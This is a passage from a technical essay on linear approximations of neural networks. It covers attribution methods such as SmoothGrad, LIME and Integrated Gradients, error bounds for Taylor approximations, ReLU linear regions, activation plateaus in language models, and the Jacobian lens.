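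SmoothGrad and C-LIME differ in how many samples they need to reach this result. Each SmoothGrad sample uses a backward pass, which gives a derivative for every input, while each C-LIME sample gives only one number, the network's output. An ordinary least-squares fit to all 150,528 pixel values has no unique solution with fewer than 150,529 samples. Image versions of LIME usually group the pixels into patches, so they fit far fewer coefficients. Agarwal and colleagues derive bounds in which the number of samples grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs for SmoothGrad, and slightly faster than the number of inputs for C-LIME. In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than these bounds, and SmoothGrad converged faster.

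Agarwal and colleagues also show that the averaged scores change gradually as the input moves. If the length of the gradient never exceeds G, the scores at two inputs differ by at most G/σ times the distance between them. Their paper states the bound as G/(2σ), which is too small for functions such as |x|, whose gradient changes sign. For ReLU with σ = 1, the G/σ bound means that the scores at −0.1 and 0.1 differ by at most 0.2. They actually differ by 0.08, rising from 0.46 to 0.54, while the plain gradient jumps from 0 to 1.

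C-LIME works for some models that SmoothGrad can't handle. Stein's lemma holds for functions with kinks but not for functions with jumps. A classifier that outputs only a label has a gradient of zero wherever the gradient exists, so SmoothGrad returns zero. C-LIME fits a linear function to the classifier's outputs, so it still finds a slope near the boundary between two classes.

### A common framework

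Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend this connection to eight attribution methods. In their framework, an explanation of a network f at x₀ is the simple model g that minimizes the expected loss

E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)],

where ξ is a random alteration of the input. Four choices define a method: the class of simple models (linear functions for all eight), the distribution of ξ, how ξ alters the input, and the loss ℓ. The loss is either the squared difference between the outputs of f and g or the squared difference between their gradients. With the second kind, called gradient matching, the best w is the average gradient, because the mean of a set of vectors minimizes the total squared distance to them. This holds for any finite sample of alterations, so it gives SmoothGrad exactly. The squared-error loss gives it only in expectation.

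| Method | Alteration of the input | Loss | Score if f(x) = Σwᵢxᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | add Gaussian noise, σ → 0 | gradient matching | wᵢ |
| SmoothGrad | add Gaussian noise | gradient matching | wᵢ |
| C-LIME | add Gaussian noise | squared error | wᵢ |
| Gradient × input | multiply by factors close to 1 | gradient matching | wᵢxᵢ |
| LIME | switch random features off | squared error | wᵢxᵢ |
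| Occlusion | switch one feature off | squared error | wᵢxᵢ |

The remaining two methods are KernelSHAP, which resembles LIME but weights the alterations differently, and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT don't fit the framework. They change the rules of the backward pass, so they can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

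The last column of the table shows which methods return sensitivities and which return contributions. For the function 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ at (1, 10), the methods that add noise return the sensitivities (3, 0.5), and those that multiply by it return the contributions (3, 5). Han and colleagues recommend that a method recover f when f is linear, and they say wᵢxᵢ fails to do this on continuous data. That is a sensible test for a sensitivity, but someone who wants to know how much each input contributed to the output would consider wᵢxᵢ the right answer.

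When the network isn't linear, the scores also depend on how the inputs are altered. For the gated unit a·sigmoid(b) at a = 2, b = 1, each input can be kept or set to zero, which gives four combinations. A linear fit to all four, equally weighted and with a free constant, scores a at 1.231 and b at 0.231, while gradient × input scores them at 1.462 and 0.393.

Mucsányi and colleagues use a narrower notion of approximation. Among the methods in their overview, which doesn't include SmoothGrad, only the gradient linearizes the whole network as a function of the input itself. LIME's model is instead linear in the on/off switches. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a model with binary inputs is not a true approximation of one with continuous inputs.

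### The no-free-lunch theorem

Each method is a fit to one neighbourhood, and Han and colleagues state a theorem to the effect that none is best everywhere. Let d be the smallest worst-case loss over the entire input domain that any model in the simple class can achieve. Even if an explanation g* has a small loss throughout one neighbourhood of x₀, its largest loss on some other neighbourhood is at least d.

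The second neighbourhood in the proof is the line from x₀ to the input in the domain where g* fits f worst. The largest loss on this line is therefore the worst-case loss of g* over the domain. This loss is at least d, because d is defined as the smallest worst-case loss that any simple model can achieve.

For ReLU on inputs from −1 to 1, with absolute error as the loss and straight lines as the simple models, d is 0.25. The tangent at 0.1 is exact between 0 and 0.2. The theorem guarantees a neighbourhood where the tangent's error reaches at least 0.25, and on the interval from −1 to 0.1 it reaches 1.

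This theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The second neighbourhood may extend across the whole domain, so the theorem doesn't show that an explanation fails on neighbourhoods of similar size, or on any that a user would care about. The proof doesn't use the good fit on the first neighbourhood, so it works equally well for a bad explanation. The theorem also concerns the largest loss, although all the methods minimize an average. If f belongs to the simple class, d is zero and the theorem is trivial.

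An experiment by Han and colleagues more directly supports the practical point. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 national statistics and explained its predictions for 100 test cases using several methods. For each method, they altered the features with the lowest scores, which should hardly affect the output if the scores are right. When they set these features to zero, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion performed best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad performed best. Which methods performed best therefore depended largely on how the features were altered.

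### One linear map for a whole dataset

The neighbourhood can also be the entire distribution of the data. For random inputs X and outputs Y, the same least-squares calculation gives

W = C_YX C_XX⁻¹ and b = E[Y] − W·E[X],

where C_XX is the covariance matrix of the inputs and C_YX is the covariance between outputs and inputs. If X were Gaussian, Stein's lemma would make W the average Jacobian over the data. The vectors inside a language model aren't exactly Gaussian, so the two generally differ.

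Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, use this formula to make language models faster. They run a model on 256 samples of ordinary text, record the vectors that enter and leave each attention layer, and replace some of the layers with the fitted W and b. They treat each token as a separate observation, so the new layer computes a token's output from that token's vector alone. It no longer moves information between tokens, which is the purpose of attention.

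The layers are chosen using an upper bound on the error of the linear fit. The error is measured as a fraction of the output variance, and the bound is Σᵢ(1 − ρᵢ²), where the canonical correlations ρᵢ measure how well linear combinations of the inputs predict linear combinations of the outputs. The bound is useful mainly for ranking layers, because it can be far larger than the actual error. The actual error can't exceed 1, since predicting the mean output already gives an error of 1, but with 4,096 coordinates and every correlation at 0.99, the bound would be about 82.

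Mistral-7B, a language model with 32 layers, averages 70.2% on eight benchmarks. It scores 70.0% with 8 attention layers replaced by linear maps, 68.3% with 12, and 58.8% with 16. Deleting the same number of attention layers gives 69.4%, 66.5% and 52.9%. At 12 and 16 layers, the linear maps clearly preserve something that deletion loses. At 8 layers, deletion lowers the score by only 0.8 points, so the model hardly needs those layers for these benchmarks, and the result is poor evidence that they are close to linear. The comparison is also imperfect because the deletion method uses a different criterion to choose its layers.

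A fit of this kind suits compression better than attribution, because W is the same for every prompt. For example, the best-fit line for ReLU over standard normal inputs has a slope of 0.5, but ReLU's derivative is 1 at an input of 3 and 0 at an input of −3.

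## Bounds on the error of the linear approximation

The definition of the derivative implies that the remainder shrinks faster than the change in the input, but it doesn't bound the remainder for any particular change. To get a bound, we need to know how much the Jacobian varies between the old input and the new one.

### The remainder as an integral

Suppose the input moves from x to x + h along a straight line. After a fraction t of the way, the Jacobian is J(x + th), so adding up the output's changes along the line gives

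f(x + h) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + th)h dt.

The linear approximation uses J(x) for the whole line and predicts J(x)h. The remainder is the difference:

r(h) = ∫₀¹ [J(x + th) − J(x)]h dt.

All of the error comes from variation in the Jacobian. To bound it, let L be a constant such that ‖J(x + th) − J(x)‖ ≤ Lt‖h‖ for every t between 0 and 1. (The norm of a matrix is the greatest length that it gives to any unit vector.) The length of the integrand is then at most Lt‖h‖², and the integral of t from 0 to 1 is ½, so

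‖r(h)‖ ≤ ½L‖h‖².

For a single twice-differentiable output, we can take the curvature constant L to be the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, anywhere on the line between x and x + h. For f(x) = x², L is 2 and the remainder is exactly h², which equals the bound ½Lh², so the factor of ½ can't be smaller in general.

The same derivation works for a vector of outputs, but the mean value theorem, a common shortcut for one output, does not extend to this case. The theorem finds a single point on the line where the derivative gives the exact change, and different outputs may need different points. For example, (cos t, sin t) returns to its starting value as t goes from 0 to 2π, although its derivative has length 1 everywhere. Bounding each output separately with its own constant Lⱼ and combining the constants into √(L₁² + … + Lₘ²) also works, but for 1,000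 outputs with equal constants this bound can be up to about 32 times larger than necessary.

When no value of L is available, we can still check a linear prediction by running the network on the changed values. In *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, Zhang (2026) uses the Jacobian to choose a few of a language model's activations to change and how much to change each one. Because the joint effects are nonlinear, Zhang then runs the altered model to see whether the output reached its target.

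### The gated unit

The derivative of a·sigmoid(b) with respect to b is 0.393 at a = 2, b = 1. If b increases to 2, the linear approximation therefore gives a change of 0.393. The true change is 0.299, so the error is 0.094.

The second derivative with respect to b is a·s(1 − s)(1 − 2s), where s = sigmoid(b). Its absolute value is 0.182 at b = 1, rises to 0.192 near b = 1.32 and falls to 0.160 at b = 2. The bound is ½ × 0.192 × 1² = 0.096, only slightly above the actual error, because the second derivative keeps the same sign and varies little over this interval. For the larger move from 1 to 5, the error is 1.05 and the bound is 1.54.

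The bound is looser when several inputs change at once. If a also rises from 2 to 3 while b moves from 1 to 2, the predicted change is 1.124 and the true change is 1.180, an error of 0.056. The largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian on this line is 0.312, and the squared length of the change is 2, so the bound is 0.312, more than five times the error. The bound does not account for the partial cancellation between the gate's flattening, which lowers the output relative to the prediction, and the interaction between a and b, which raises it.

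We can also turn the bound around to ask how far an input can move before the error exceeds a fraction τ of the predicted change. If u is the direction of the change, the error stays within that fraction as long as

‖h‖ ≤ 2τ‖Ju‖/L.

For b alone and τ = 10%, this gives 2 × 0.1 × 0.393/0.192 = 0.41. At that distance the actual error is 9.8%.

### ReLU networks and the nearest boundary

Within a linear region, the Jacobian of a ReLU network is constant, so its Lipschitz constant L is zero and the approximation is exact. The Jacobian jumps at the region's boundary, so no finite L bounds its rate of change along a line that crosses the boundary. We therefore need the distance to the boundary to know how far from the input the approximation is guaranteed to stay exact.

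Let z be the weighted sum, including the bias, that enters a hidden unit. A change h that stays within the region turns z into z + ∇z·h, and the unit switches on or off when this value passes zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ∇z·h is at most ‖∇z‖‖h‖ in absolute value, so the shortest change that could switch the unit has length |z|/‖∇z‖. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, prove that the distance to the nearest boundary is

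min |z|/‖∇z‖, taken over all hidden units.

For a unit in a deep layer, ∇z is correct only until some earlier unit switches. This doesn't affect the minimum of |z|/‖∇z‖ over all units, because an earlier unit that switches first has a smaller value.

The ReLU unit from the first section, ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) at (2, 1), has z = 2 and ∇z = (2, −1), so the distance to the boundary z = 0 is 2/√5 ≈ 0.894, and the nearest boundary point is (1.2, 1.4). If the input continues past that point in the same direction, the true output stays at zero, but the linear prediction keeps falling by √5 ≈ 2.236 per unit of distance. At a total distance of 1.5, the prediction is −1.354, so the error is 1.354.

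A line through a large network can cross many boundaries. If the slope of the output along the line jumps by s₁ at distance d₁, by s₂ at distance d₂ and so on, the remainder at distance D is the sum of sₖ(D − dₖ) over all the boundaries crossed. Each boundary's contribution grows in proportion to the distance beyond it, but the total error can stay small after hundreds of crossings if the jumps are small or cancel out.

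Computing the radius requires the gradient of every hidden unit, and each gradient would normally need its own backward pass. Lee and colleagues instead copy the network with its pattern of active units fixed and feed the copy all the unit vectors and the zero vector in parallel. Subtracting the result for the zero vector from the result for each unit vector gives the derivatives. In their tests, a training step was about 12 times faster with this method than with backpropagation.

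For 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in a four-layer network, the median radius was 0.0006 and the largest was 0.0091. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing a single pixel by one grey level (1/255) moves the image by 0.0039, more than six times the median radius. Every test image lay in a region of its own. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018), a paper on guarantees that small input changes won't alter a classification, similarly found that the regions of normally trained networks were too small for meaningful guarantees.

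Training can enlarge the regions. Lee and colleagues penalized hidden units with a large gradient or with |z| below 1. This raised the median radius to 0.0092 with accuracy unchanged at 98%, and to 0.0297 with accuracy at 97%. At 97% accuracy, some regions contained several test images, including similar-looking digits from different classes, such as a 1 and a 7.

The benefit was much smaller for an 18-layer network on colour photographs. Calculating the radius took too much computation with about 270,000 inputs, so Lee and colleagues instead sampled how much the gradient changed near each image. Their penalty reduced the median of the largest change by only about 6%.

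A small radius is also pessimistic, because it is the shortest distance that switches a unit. With 784 inputs, as in the digit images, a move in a random direction typically has to be about 40 times as long to switch the same unit.

### Worst-case bounds for deep networks

For a smooth network, we could try to bound the curvature of each layer and combine the results. Let K be the largest factor by which a layer can stretch a small change, known as its Lipschitz constant. If a network applies q and then g, the chain rule gives

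L ≤ L_g K_q² + K_g L_q.

The first term contains K_q twice, because q stretches both the distance over which the Jacobian of g varies and the change that this Jacobian multiplies. For N layers that all have the same K and the same curvature constant c, applying the rule repeatedly gives

L ≤ cK^(N−1)(1 + K + … + K^(N−1)).

With 32 layers and c = 1, this bound is 32 for K = 1, about 3,900 for K = 1.1, and about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ for K = 2. For K = 2, even a change of length one billionth has an error bound of about 4.6.

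The actual curvature is usually far below the bound. It would reach the bound only if each layer's most stretched direction fed into the direction that the next layer stretches most, at an input where every layer also has its greatest curvature. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has K = 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged.

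Dot-product attention is worse still, because it has no finite K that holds for all inputs. For example, take two tokens whose embeddings are single numbers, x₁ and x₂, and let the queries, keys and values all equal the embeddings. The output at the second token is

(1 − α)x₂ + αx₁, with α = sigmoid(x₁x₂ − x₂²).

At x₂ = 0, each token receives half the attention, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is ½ + x₁²/4. This is 25.5 for x₁ = 10 and 2,500.5 for x₁ = 100. A small change in x₂ shifts attention between the tokens, and the effect of that shift grows with the distance between their values. The derivative changes at a rate of x₁/2 as x₁ varies, so there is no global curvature constant either.

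Language models usually normalize vectors before attention, which makes a finite constant possible. The constant can still be very large, because RMSNorm without its learned weights gives a vector of 4,096 coordinates a squared length of 4,096. The derivative of normalization is also large when its input is close to zero.

### Measuring the error near one input

Researchers can instead search for the largest error near a given input. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, used the measure

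γ(ε) = max |f(x + h) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·h| over all ‖h‖ ≤ ε,

where f is the training loss. This is the worst-case error E_J(ε) from the previous section, for one output. The search follows the gradient of the error and may miss the true maximum, so it gives a lower limit on the worst case, whereas the Taylor bound gives an upper limit. Qin and colleagues also penalized γ during training. The loss can change by at most |∇f(x)·h| + γ(ε), so keeping both terms small protects the network against small malicious changes.

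Srinivas, Matoba and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, instead measure curvature directly, dividing the norm of the Hessian by the length of the gradient plus a small constant, which prevents division by zero. This normalized curvature doesn't depend on the scale of the output. If it stays below C near x, the error for a step along the gradient is at most 10% of the predicted change in output, for steps of length up to 0.2/C. The measure suits networks with smooth activation functions, because the Hessian of a ReLU network is zero wherever it exists.

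Measuring curvature only at x can be misleading, even for a smooth function. The function x + 0.001·sin(10,000x) has a second derivative of zero at x = 0, so its normalized curvature is also zero there, but the tangent at 0 is badly wrong at x = 0.01. The second derivative reaches 100,000 elsewhere, and using that value for L guarantees an error of at most 10% only up to a distance of 0.000022.

### How far activations in a language model can move

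For a single transformer layer, the linear prediction is reasonably accurate over short distances. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) perturbed a layer's input by α times a fixed vector and compared the layer's response with the Jacobian's prediction. Across 46 randomly selected Jacobians, the error was consistently around 5% for α between −0.1 and 0.1. If curvature were the only source of error, this percentage would shrink towards zero as α does, so another source, such as rounding in low-precision arithmetic, may also contribute.

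*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) reports that linear approximations of single layers are accurate in several language models, and that a layer's Jacobians at different activations are strongly correlated. The paper's method for steering a model's behaviour depends on this correlation, because it computes each layer's Jacobian at an average activation and reuses it for other prompts.

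This work is weaker evidence for linearity than it may seem, for two reasons. Each layer adds its result to its input, so every layer's Jacobian includes the identity matrix, which makes any two of them similar to begin with. The steering method measures the remaining distance to its target at each layer and adjusts, so it can succeed even when the linear predictions are somewhat wrong.

Over many layers, the response can be far from linear. The residual stream is the vector at each token to which successive layers add their results. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, proposed that small perturbations to real residual stream activations should barely change the output until the perturbation is large enough to move it off a plateau.

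Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested this in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They recorded the last token's activation after the first layer for two prompts, then moved from one activation to the other in small steps and ran the later layers normally. If the response were linear, the output's distance from the original output would grow in proportion to the distance moved.

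One of their pairs of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" as its last word. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then levelled off. For two prompts about an old book that differed only in ending with "mist" or "dust", the output changed at an almost constant rate. Janiak and colleagues then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts and found sharper jumps in larger models and after more training. Models with random weights responded almost linearly, so training must produce the plateaus.

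A saturated gate has the same effect on a small scale. In a·sigmoid(b) with a = 2, moving b from 5 to −5 lowers the output by 1.973, but the derivative at b = 5 predicts a fall of only 0.133. The Jacobian on a plateau correctly describes the small effect of a small change but contains no information about the jump.

Janiak and colleagues also counted how many of the 4,864 gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign between the two prompts. Hundreds or thousands did, although the output usually jumped only once. These gates are smooth, so a sign change is only analogous to crossing a ReLU boundary. Still, the count suggests that an approximation can remain useful far beyond the nearest boundary.

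The cause of the plateaus is uncertain. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found them around real activations but not around random points drawn from the distribution of activations, and interpreted this as a sign of error correction. Attention could also produce plateaus, because softmax weights barely change once they are close to 0 or 1. But *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge* did not find attention responsible for the plateaus in real models.

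In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the resistance depends on direction. They rotated activations at an early layer of six models and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the network passed a threshold, both for pairs of directions and for mixtures of the two. If the response to a change v were linear, its length would be ‖Jv‖. The square of this length is quadratic in v, so the thresholds would trace an ellipse. They fitted a more general curve with an exponent p, where p = 2 gives an ellipse and a larger p means that mixtures have less effect than the pure directions.

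Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim obtained directions that represent concepts from contrasting prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In Google's Gemma-2-9B, p averaged 2.42 for these directions and 2.03 for random ones. The difference is consistent across their tests but not large. If a model is equally sensitive to two directions, p = 2.42 means that an even mixture must go about 6% further than either direction alone to reach the threshold. Even p = 2 does not show that the response is linear, because a plateau can have an elliptical edge. The researchers interpret their results as evidence that models suppress noise while preserving meaningful signals, but they acknowledge that plateaus may instead reflect a general robustness that models learn in training.

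Later layers can also reverse large changes. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), researchers turned a few directions that help determine the next token almost completely away from their original orientation. By the second-to-last layer, seven models had returned these directions to within 0.19° to 1.72° of that orientation. Mixtral and the GPT-OSS models mostly recovered less well, with deviations of up to about 30° remaining on another set of prompts. These multi-layer experiments don't compare the response with the Jacobian's prediction, so they give only indirect evidence about the size of the remainder.

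### Curvature and manipulated gradient maps

Curvature also limits how much someone can change a gradient map by altering the input. If the gradient has curvature constant L, moving the input by a distance ε changes the gradient by at most Lε. This bound applies to a fixed network, whereas Anders and colleagues manipulated maps by changing the network.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, showed that barely visible changes to an image can make its gradient map resemble a chosen picture while the network's output stays almost the same. The altered image therefore stays close to a surface of constant output. They prove that the gradient's direction can change by at most the greatest curvature of that surface times the distance travelled along it.

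Their remedy is to replace ReLU with a smooth function when computing the map:

softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^(βz))/β.

The second derivative of softplus is at most β/4, and softplus approaches ReLU as β grows. In the ReLU unit above, an arbitrarily small move across the boundary changes the gradient by √5 ≈ 2.236. With softplus and β = 1, the curvature constant is 5/4, so a move of length 0.1 changes the gradient by at most 0.125.

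The smoothed map describes a slightly different network. At (2, 1), the softplus unit outputs 2.127 instead of 2, and its gradient is 0.881 times the original. The slope of softplus, sigmoid(βz), is also the average slope of ReLU when logistic noise is added to z. Smoothing therefore resembles SmoothGrad, but with noise inside each unit instead of at the input.

### What one gradient reveals about the rest of a function

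A bound on curvature also determines whether a gradient provides any information about other inputs. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with a class of functions that f could belong to, keep only those that match the prediction f(x₀), and then keep only those that also match the gradient at x₀. They call the gradient informative if the second step reduces the Rademacher complexity of the remaining set, which measures how well its functions can fit random labels of +1 and −1 at random inputs.

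For the class of all differentiable functions with values between −1 and 1, the gradient is never informative. Take a finite set of random inputs and any function in the class that fits their labels well and has the right value at x₀. With probability 1, none of the inputs is exactly x₀, so some small ball around x₀ contains none of them. We can alter the function inside this ball to give it the required gradient at x₀ without changing its value there or at any of the random inputs. The functions with the right value and gradient at x₀ can therefore fit labels just as well as the larger set of functions that need only have the right value.

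The same argument works for functions whose gradient has bounded length, and for functions that stay within a small distance of a linear function but may have steep ripples. It fails if the gradient's rate of change is also bounded, because the function then can't bend quickly enough inside a small ball. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is informative in this case.

Knowing the gradient at x₀ lets us predict nearby outputs more precisely. Suppose the gradient's length is at most 1 and L is 1. If we know only f(x₀), the output at a distance of 0.1 from x₀ could differ from f(x₀) by up to 0.1. If we also know the gradient at x₀, the output must lie within 0.005 of the linear prediction, by the Taylor bound.

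Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations are meaningless for auditing and regulation unless the developer also vouches that the function is simple or the explanation is stable. Their theorem is less decisive in practice. Trained networks are a much narrower class than all differentiable functions, so the negative result doesn't show that their gradients are uninformative. The positive result holds for any finite limit on the curvature, even 9.2 × 10¹⁸, and guarantees only some reduction in complexity, however small.

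A developer can also supply a radius within which the gradient changes no faster than a stated rate. Günther and colleagues prove that supplying this radius makes the gradient informative for functions with bounded gradients, even if their curvature is unbounded elsewhere. In a ReLU network, the distance from the input to the nearest boundary of its linear region is such a radius, since the gradient is constant within it. For the normally trained digit network of Lee and colleagues, however, such a guarantee for one test image would not cover any of the other 9,999.

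## Averaging Jacobians along a path or over many texts

If we average the Jacobian over the line between two inputs instead of taking it at one end, the linear approximation has no remainder.

### From a baseline to the input

Let x be the input to explain and x′ a baseline, such as an all-black image. For the straight line from x′ to x, the integral formula from the previous section becomes

f(x) − f(x′) = J̄(x − x′), with J̄ = ∫₀¹ J(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

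This is exact at any distance. It also holds for a ReLU network when the line crosses boundaries between linear regions, because a finite number of kinks doesn't affect the integral.

For a single output, the right side is a sum with one term per input. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, uses these terms as contributions:

contribution of input i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dt,

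with the derivative taken at each point of the line. The contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the method is complete for any network. It also repairs the failure of gradient × input for min(x, 5) at x = 8. Starting from 0, the derivative is 1 for the first five-eighths of the way and 0 after that, so x gets 8 × 5/8 = 5, the whole output.

For the gated unit a·sigmoid(b) at a = 2, b = 1, with (0, 0) as the baseline, the line is a = 2t, b = t. Writing s for sigmoid(t), the contributions are

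- for a: 2 ∫₀¹ s dt = 2 ln((1 + e)/2) = 1.240
- for b: ∫₀¹ 2t·s(1 − s) dt = 0.222

They add up to 1.462, which is the output, since the output at the baseline is 0. The sum of the gradient × input scores exceeded the output by 0.393.

The averaged gradient is (0.620, 0.222), compared with (0.731, 0.393) at the input itself. It gives the exact change in output from the baseline to the input, but it is less accurate than the gradient at the input for small changes around the input. It predicts that the earlier rise in b from 1 to 1.1 adds only 0.0222 to the output, when the actual increase is 0.0384.

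### Other baselines and other paths

Any two contributions that add up to 1.462 satisfy completeness, so the values we get depend on the baseline and the path.

Moving the baseline to (0, −4), where the gate is almost shut, changes the contributions to 0.518 for a and 0.944 for b. The output is 0 at both baselines, so the total stays the same, but the ranking reverses. An input that equals its baseline value always gets a contribution of zero, so with a black baseline, the black pixels of a photograph get none even if the network relies on them.

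The attributions also depend on the path. Suppose we start at (0, 0) and raise b first, then a. The output stays at 0 while a is 0, so b gets 0 and a gets 1.462. In the reverse order, a gets 1 and b gets 0.462. Averaging over the two orders gives 1.231 for a and 0.231 for b. These are the Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a joint result in game theory, and they equal the coefficients of the earlier linear fit to the four on/off combinations. The straight line, which changes both inputs at once, gives values close to these here, but it needn't in general.

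The inputs along the line may also be unlike any real data. In the fireboat example, the probability barely changed until the photograph had lost about 80% of its brightness. With a black baseline, most of the total therefore comes from gradients at very dark images. The contributions account for the rise in probability from black to full brightness, but we learn little from them about how the network behaves near the original photograph.

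### Exact path integrals in ReLU networks

Software approximates the integral by averaging over points along the path, usually between 20 and 1,000. The usual advice is to add points until the contributions sum to approximately f(x) − f(x′). This is a weak check because errors in different pixels can cancel.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured the error by computing the integral exactly. Their algorithm follows the line through the network one layer at a time. Within a segment where all earlier units keep their on/off state, a ReLU unit's input changes linearly, so two values are enough to find where it crosses zero, and the algorithm splits the segment there. The gradient is constant on each final segment, so computing it once per segment gives the exact integral.

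For the unit ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) at (2, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, the ReLU's input is 3t − 1 at a fraction t of the way along the straight path from the baseline. The gradient is zero for the first third of the path and (2, −1) for the rest, so its average is (4/3, −2/3). Multiplying by the inputs 2 and 1 gives contributions of 2.667 and −0.667, which add up to the output of 2. If the gradient is averaged over only the ten points t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9, the unit is active at six of them and the contributions are 2.4 and −0.6, each 10% too small in magnitude.

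Sotoudeh and Thakur ran the comparison on the test images of CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs, with three convolutional networks and a black baseline. Using the usual check to choose the number of points gave mean relative errors of 24.95%, 24.05% and 45.34%. The exact computation needed an average of about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 gradients per image.

A good approximation needs far fewer points. To come within 5% of the exact result, the standard sum needed on average 137, 150 and 269 points, and the trapezoidal rule, which gives the two end points half weight, needed 92, 92 and 223. These averages exclude images that needed more than 1,000 points. The large errors therefore came more from a poor stopping rule than from difficulty in the integral. The exact method works for the logits of piecewise linear networks, but not for softmax probabilities or transformers, because their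 gradients vary within every segment.

### One matrix for a relation

J̄ applies to one input and one baseline. Averaging Jacobians over many texts instead gives a single matrix that can be used on new texts, but it is only approximate on them.

An early example is linear relation decoding, in which Hernandez and colleagues used Jacobians to build one linear map per relation, from a language model's representation of a subject to its representation of the object. For instance, the map for "plays instrument" takes "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". They averaged the Jacobian over a few example facts and multiplied it by a constant greater than 1, because the average understated how much the object's representation changes from one subject to another. A derivative can understate a large change, for example when a gate is saturated and its derivative is close to zero. Multiplying by a constant corrects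 the size of the predicted change but not its direction.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic applied the averaging to a model's general output instead of a single relation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call the method the Jacobian lens. It translates an activation in the middle of a model into a ranked list of words, in four steps:

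1. Run the model on a text and record the residual stream hₗ,ₜ at layer l and token position t.
2. Compute the Jacobian of the final residual stream at position t′ with respect to hₗ,ₜ, for position t itself and every later position.
3. Average these matrices over all pairs of positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The result is one square matrix Jₗ per layer.
4. For a new activation h, compute softmax(W·norm(Jₗh)), where norm is the model's final normalization and W is the matrix that turns its result into logits. Sort the tokens by score.

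The third step takes one backward pass per text for each coordinate of the residual stream, and each pass covers all layers and positions at once. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) needed about three hours for a 27-billion-parameter model. After that, reading an activation takes little more than one matrix multiplication.

A derivative describes the effect of small changes in h, but the fourth step multiplies Jₗ by the whole activation. Before normalization, a token's score is the sum of each coordinate of h times an averaged partial derivative, so the lens is a form of gradient × input with an averaged gradient. These scores need not add up to the model's actual logits. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the readouts as descriptions, not as the model's next-token predictions or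 as evidence that the model uses the information.

### Why Gurnee and colleagues average

According to Gurnee and colleagues, a Jacobian from a single text mixes a general disposition to put a concept into words with the particular use of that concept in that text. Averaging over many texts is meant to keep the general disposition.

For example, with b = 1, the gated unit's gradient is (0.731, 0.393) in a context where a = 2 and (0.731, −0.393) in one where a = −2. The average is (0.731, 0). It keeps the effect of raising a, which is the same in both contexts, but not the effect of raising b, which has opposite signs in the two contexts and cancels.

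The mean effect of a small change δ on a token's score is the averaged gradient times δ, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that a small change along the averaged gradient therefore raises the score more on average than any other change of the same length. In any single context, a change in another direction may raise it much more.

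In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to think of a sport and name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. When they replaced the activation's component along the "Soccer" vector with one along the "Rugby" vector, the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new word in the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials.

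They also split independently obtained concept vectors into a combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part made up only 6–7% of the variance, but swaps using it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder at the same size. This is good evidence that the averaged directions affect what the model says, though the result is less surprising given that the lens selects directions by their effect on output.

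### Comparison with the logit lens

The older logit lens applies the final normalization and W directly to an intermediate activation. This is equivalent to setting Jₗ to the identity matrix, which assumes that a concept has the same direction at every layer. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the assumption is reasonable near the end of a model and becomes worse in earlier layers.

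To answer one question, the model had to work out "Mars" and then "red". The Jacobian lens and the logit lens both listed these words in the later layers. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens listed "color", while the logit lens gave fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens, which fits a map for each layer to match the model's final prediction, gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards and mostly missed the intermediate step.

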